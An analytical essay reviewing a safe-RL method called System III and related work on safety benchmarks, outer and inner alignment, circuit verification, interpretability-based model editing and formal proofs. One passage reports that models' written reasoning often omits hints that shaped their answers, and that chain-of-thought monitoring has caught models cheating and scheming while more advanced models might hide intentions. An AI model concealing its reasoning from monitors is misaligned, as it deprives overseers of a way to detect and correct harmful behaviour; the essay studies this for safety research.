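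System III also differed from the other methods in several ways. It learned with A3C from a reward based on the rule, and it used predictions from a forward model. The other methods used PPO or TRPO and, in the standard version of the benchmark, a task reward that includes a bonus for moving towards the target. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Running A3C with the rule applied to the real next state would have isolated the forward model's contribution, but the paper reports no such test.

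### Safe during training or afterwards?

A claim about safe exploration concerns accidents while the agent is learning. The paper describes the Safety Gym scores as coming from evaluation in the text, but as metrics "from training" in the captions. If the text is right, the scores show that the finished agents were fairly safe, but not how many hazards they entered while learning. The captions closely follow the wording of a table by Ray and colleagues, which reports metrics "from the conclusion of training". If Barez and colleagues meant the same, both descriptions could refer to the end of the run.

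OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), presents the benchmark as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect constraints while training. To measure this, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, and advise against counting only separate test runs. Barez and colleagues do not report the cost rate. The CartPole curves come closer, since 2,500 test runs spread over training give a fair picture of how the policy's safety developed, but they also leave out what happened during learning itself.

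An average also doesn't show what kind of violations occurred. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, point out that expected cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones, and propose a measure based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps. If System III's 0.95 is a share of steps, it could mean 50 brief touches in an episode or one stay of 50 steps inside a hazard.

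Barez and colleagues write that System III acted safely "after a small amount of interaction", but the Safety Gym tables do not show how many steps any method needed.

### Replication and newer results

Published code could settle most of these questions, but neither the paper nor the web page where Barez and colleagues list it links to any. There appears to be no independent replication. Two recent comparisons of safe RL methods, by Tomilin and colleagues and by Wagner and colleagues, together cover about a dozen constrained algorithms but not System III.

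Researchers now mostly use Safety-Gymnasium, a maintained successor to Safety Gym, or benchmarks modelled on it. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe RL methods on eight such tasks. The method closest to System III's design subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed rate. It met the cost budget of 25 in 88% of the easiest environments but only 25% of the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 88% of the easiest and 100% of the hardest, though it earned little reward. This roughly reverses the ranking in the System III paper and suggests that a fixed reward for safety works poorly as the number of hazards increases.

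Every method still struggles when the budget is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, counted the episodes without a violation. When the Point robot had to reach goals among dense hazards, PPO-Lagrangian avoided violations in 47% of episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian did so in 79% but achieved almost nothing at the task, while their own method reached 68% with much better returns. For the hardest tasks, they recommend adding safeguards that operate when the trained robot is in use. In continuing work on the multiplier, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept average costs within budget in all six of their test settings. *SafeDojo* (2026) combines a Lagrangian penalty with a learned model that generates video of the predicted results of a robot's actions, so the robot, unlike System III's, can make its mistakes in simulation.

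## From satisfied constraints to verified systems

System III's safety score of 0.95 is evidence that the trained robots usually obeyed a rule in the test runs. It does not prove that they always obey it, and even a proof would not show that the rule matches what people want.

More testing can strengthen the evidence that an agent is safe, but it can't prove that the agent will never fail. If an agent completes n independent runs without a violation, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about one in 333, and this estimate holds only while later runs resemble the tested ones. Verification replaces the sample with a proof or an exhaustive check. For example, the program that built the water-tank shield checked every situation its model allowed. The result applies to a real tank only if the valve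 and pipes behave as the model assumes.

A proof for System III would need a description of everything the environment might do and a way to work out the policy network's choice in every state, but Barez and colleagues offer neither.

### The claim about outer alignment

They do make a large claim about what people want. The paper ends by stating that the work "provides a solution for outer alignment", and leaves problems with inner alignment to later research. It defines neither term. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced both in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers intended. Inner alignment means that the goal the trained system pursues matches the training objective. (Hubinger and colleagues reserved the second term for systems that themselves search for plans, but many researchers use it more loosely.)

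Suppose an expert writes a rule that a warehouse robot must stay half a metre from every shelf and every person, but doesn't think of the glass panels that staff sometimes lean against the wall. The robot can break a panel on every trip and still satisfy the rule at every step, because the rule's "for all" covers only shelves and people. Its constraint satisfaction would be 1.0, and a proof that it always obeys the rule would be correct. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the objective left out the panels. It isn't a failure of inner alignment, since the robot learned exactly what the reward encouraged. System III has no means of detecting the omission.

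An inner failure can happen even when the rule is complete and the reward is right. If every shelf in training was blue, the robot might learn to avoid blue things rather than shelves, and then drive into the grey shelves of another warehouse.

A weaker version of the claim is defensible. The task reward often leaves safety out, and an expert's rule puts some of it back in a form that other people can read and correct. This helps with outer alignment, but only to the extent that the expert foresaw what could go wrong. The rule also has to outweigh the task reward. If it doesn't, as could happen on the slippery bridge, the combined objective is wrong even with a correct rule.

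Barez and colleagues suggest two directions for later work. One is to keep the constraints fixed while changing the environment, which would reveal that the robot had learned to avoid blue. The other is to learn constraints from the environment. These might cover the glass panels, but the agent would need some evidence that broken glass is bad, and no expert would have written the learned constraint.

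### Scoring the rules themselves

If a rule can be wrong, it would help to have a way of judging rules. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, propose one. They call a rule of behaviour a *norm* and a desirable goal, such as safety, a *value*. The score of a norm is the average change in how well the value is served, taken over every step of every path that the norm allows:

D = (1/|P|) Σₚ (1/|p|) Σ_d R(s_d, s′_d)

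P is the set of paths, |p| is the number of steps in path p, and s_d and s′_d are the states before and after step d. R is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much better or worse s′_d is than s_d.

Their example is a car that can be in one of three states: safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe, so the score is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", it can go from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and from unsafe to an accident (−0.4). Barez and Torr report an average of about −0.22 over four possible paths, so driving slowly is better aligned with safety. They don't list the four paths, and the one they describe averages −0.3. They also state that a positive R means the *first* state is preferable, which would reverse the signs in the example and therefore the ranking of the two norms.

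Because the formula counts only changes, a car that starts in the unsafe state and stays there scores 0, the same as a car that is always safe. A crash also counts for less the longer the path continues. A crash on the second step gives an average of −0.3, but if the path continues for another 58 steps with the car still wrecked, the average is only −0.01. System III's constraint reward handles this better, since a robot that stays in an unsafe state earns nothing.

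The formula also treats all paths as equally likely, so a one-in-a-million crash counts as much as an ordinary trip. Barez and Torr acknowledge this simplification, and add that listing every path is impractical in a large environment and that the method "has yet to undergo empirical validation". The method also wouldn't solve the problem of the glass panels, because somebody still has to supply R, and a person who forgot the panels when writing the rule may forget them again when scoring the states.

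### Checking the algorithm inside a network

Another way to go beyond test scores is to find out how a network produces its answers. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add whole numbers and tried to find out how the networks did it.

An earlier model by Quirke and Barez shows why they didn't rely on accuracy. It got about 99% of five-digit additions right but failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through every digit. Only about one random question in 22,000 needs a carry like that, so these systematic failures barely lowered its average accuracy. The 5% of cases in which System III broke its rule could also be systematic failures.

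The 2024 version sets a standard called "known-good". Researchers must understand the model's algorithm, have identified and tested every edge case, and know of no way the model fails. As a rule of thumb, the model should also answer a million questions without an error. Zero errors in a million is compatible with a true error rate of 3.7 per million, so the model could still get nearly 37,000 of the ten billion five-digit additions wrong. The test alone can't rule out these errors, so researchers have to do so by understanding the algorithm.

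The model writes its answer from left to right, so before writing the first digit it must determine whether a carry will reach it. The algorithm they found sorts each pair of digits into one of three classes: a sum of 10 or more always produces a carry, a sum of 8 or less never does, and a sum of 9 does so only if a carry arrives from the right. Combining these classes determines every carry before the model starts writing.

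Quirke and colleagues tested this account by copying an internal signal from one question into the network's computation for another and checking whether the answer changed as the algorithm implies. If a component transmits the carry, copying in a "carry" signal should change the next digit accordingly.

A later version of the study covers 46 models, some of which also subtract. According to its conclusion, 29 of them exceed 99.99% accuracy. In the detailed results, each of those 29 made fewer than ten errors per million on each operation, which is better than 99.999%. The full set of interventions covered only four models. For the others, the evidence is an automated search for the expected components, plus tests that disabled those components one at a time.

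One check showed that such evidence can mislead. When the researchers kept only the components on their map and disrupted the rest, addition still worked, but some digits of subtraction answers were wrong. The map had missed about ten components that back each other up, so disabling any one of them had almost no effect. Restoring them brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%.

"Verified" in the 2024 title therefore means explained and thoroughly tested, not proved. The later version aims instead for "calibrated confidence", and does not claim that the findings transfer to large language models, which add numbers by other methods.

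### Can a model's written reasoning be trusted?

Many large language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that this text is often a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, even though it seems to make these models easier to inspect.

To compute 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined something like a lookup table for numbers "near 36" and "near 60" with other addition features. But when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught at school. In another experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated. The proposed cause applies to transformers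 in general, because they compute along many routes at once and a single line of prose has room for only some of them.

The paper also gives a hypothetical example close to System III's self-driving car. The car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the text will look for the wrong fault. Of 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used chains of thought, 17 treated them as a way to interpret the model.

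Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend testing whether a model's stated reasoning steps affect its answer. Researchers can delete or reword a step and see whether the answer changes, train a second model to recognise reasoning that had no influence, or alter the internal signals that correspond to a step. A step that passes affected the answer, though the model may have left other influences unstated. They also suggest having a model draft an answer intuitively and a second process check it line by line, which is close to the idea behind the name System III. But System III's checker was a formula that could not misapply its rule, while the checker here may be another model. They warn that this second model could miss the same errors as the first.

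Critics of this position can argue that written reasoning is useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, accepts that the text may not reflect the model's computations perfectly. It argues that standard models cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down, so a harmful plan that takes complex reasoning is likely to leave traces. Monitoring has already caught models cheating on tasks and scheming. The Forum recommends monitoring as one of several layers of defence, since it will miss harms that need little reasoning and a more advanced model may learn to hide its intentions.

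The two positions are largely compatible, because a model's written reasoning can be informative without being complete. Reasoning that reveals a harmful plan is a good reason to intervene, but certifying a system depends on inferring safety from reasoning that looks harmless, which is much weaker evidence.

### Edits with "verified outcomes"

Barez's current programme tries to use such inspection to repair models. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda in which experts question a model about its decisions and order corrections in ordinary language. In the main example, a doctor asks why a medical model recommended surgery and learns that the patient's hair colour played a part. When the doctor replies that it should not matter, a software agent finds the responsible parts of the network, compares several ways of changing them,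 and applies one permanently.

The agenda promises "surgical edits with verified outcomes". In practice, verification means testing after each edit whether the unwanted influence has gone, whether other abilities have suffered, and whether the model now relies on a substitute, such as date of birth after losing access to age. These tests are sensible, but they are measurements, like System III's score.

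One of the proposed checks is weaker than the others. An "investigator", a language model trained to read the medical model's internal signals, answers questions such as whether hair colour influences the decision. One way to make the edit is to adjust the medical model's weights until the investigator answers no. The system then checks the result by asking the same investigator the same question on test cases. An edit could change the signals enough to alter the investigator's answer while hair colour still affected the recommendation. A more independent test would be to change only the hair colour in a patient's record and compare the recommendations.

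Barez acknowledges that networks are redundant and that nobody can guarantee the complete removal of a capability. The missed subtraction components show how this happens even in a tiny model. Two successful repairs may also interact and create a new fault. The system does not exist yet. The Foresight Institute's project description, *An Automated Interpretability-Driven System for Model Auditing and Control* (2026), presents it as something Barez's team will build. The main planned measure of success is whether experts catch more planted errors with the explanations than without them. This fits the position in Orgad, Barez and colleagues' *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on the insides of networks should be judged by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

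Barez now leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab in Oxford's engineering department. According to his Oxford profile, his aims include verifying whether a model's reasoning reflects its underlying computations and turning such research into tools for oversight and regulation.

This work can be read as a continuation of System III, although neither *Measuring Value Alignment* nor the 2026 agenda cites that paper. On that reading, an expert who knows the road or the patient, but not the network, still sets a standard that other people can read. System III's rules covered the agent's position and speed, while the doctor's instruction covers what happens inside the network.

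The newer approach can address faults that no rule about distances could express, but it gives up the exactness that made System III's rules attractive. Anyone with a tape measure can check whether a robot is half a metre from a shelf, but there is no comparably simple test for whether hair colour "influenced" a decision. The planned system relies partly on another neural network to judge that.

### What a proof can cover

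Abate has also supported a more formal approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), written with Dalrymple, Skalse and others. The paper describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In these terms, System III has a specification in φ and a rough world model in its forward model, but no verifier.

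Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world. On this view, the most important threats involve people, biology and whole societies, which nobody can model accurately enough for a proof to mean much. The objection is strong for a general-purpose assistant but weaker for a water tank, where engineers know the maximum flow through a pipe. Even with a perfect world model, a proof would not protect the glass panels if the specification left them out.

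Proofs about the inside of a network are possible on a small scale. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked with a model about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the very simple task of choosing a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. The proof covers a circuit, a small part of the network that does this job, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts.

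On every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program. It ignores changes that should not matter, and each of its three connections is necessary for at least some prompts. The choice also survives small disturbances to the circuit's final internal state. If every number in that state can shift by up to ε, the worst case reduces the lead of the winning mark by

ε × Σᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

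where u and v are the weights that turn the state into scores for the two marks. The choice is safe as long as the lead is larger than this. Somani proved it for ε = 0.01, and the most fragile prompt could withstand about 0.015. Running the prompts would be enough to check the choices themselves, but no amount of running could cover the infinitely many possible disturbances. The work uses SMT-style checking, which System III only mentions.

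Somani had to rebuild part of the model to get a circuit that a solver could handle. He replaced some of its standard operations with simpler ones and substituted short programs for selected attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. In an early trial on a much smaller model, retraining restored the right answers, but the network had learned to bypass the inserted program. For the larger model, Somani therefore froze everything except the program's output weights, so that training could not create a new bypass. The proof applies only to this modified model and the listed prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list.

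A small, exact circuit is not always available. Matching square and curly brackets requires essentially the same procedure as matching quotation marks, but the circuit extracted for brackets was exact only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.
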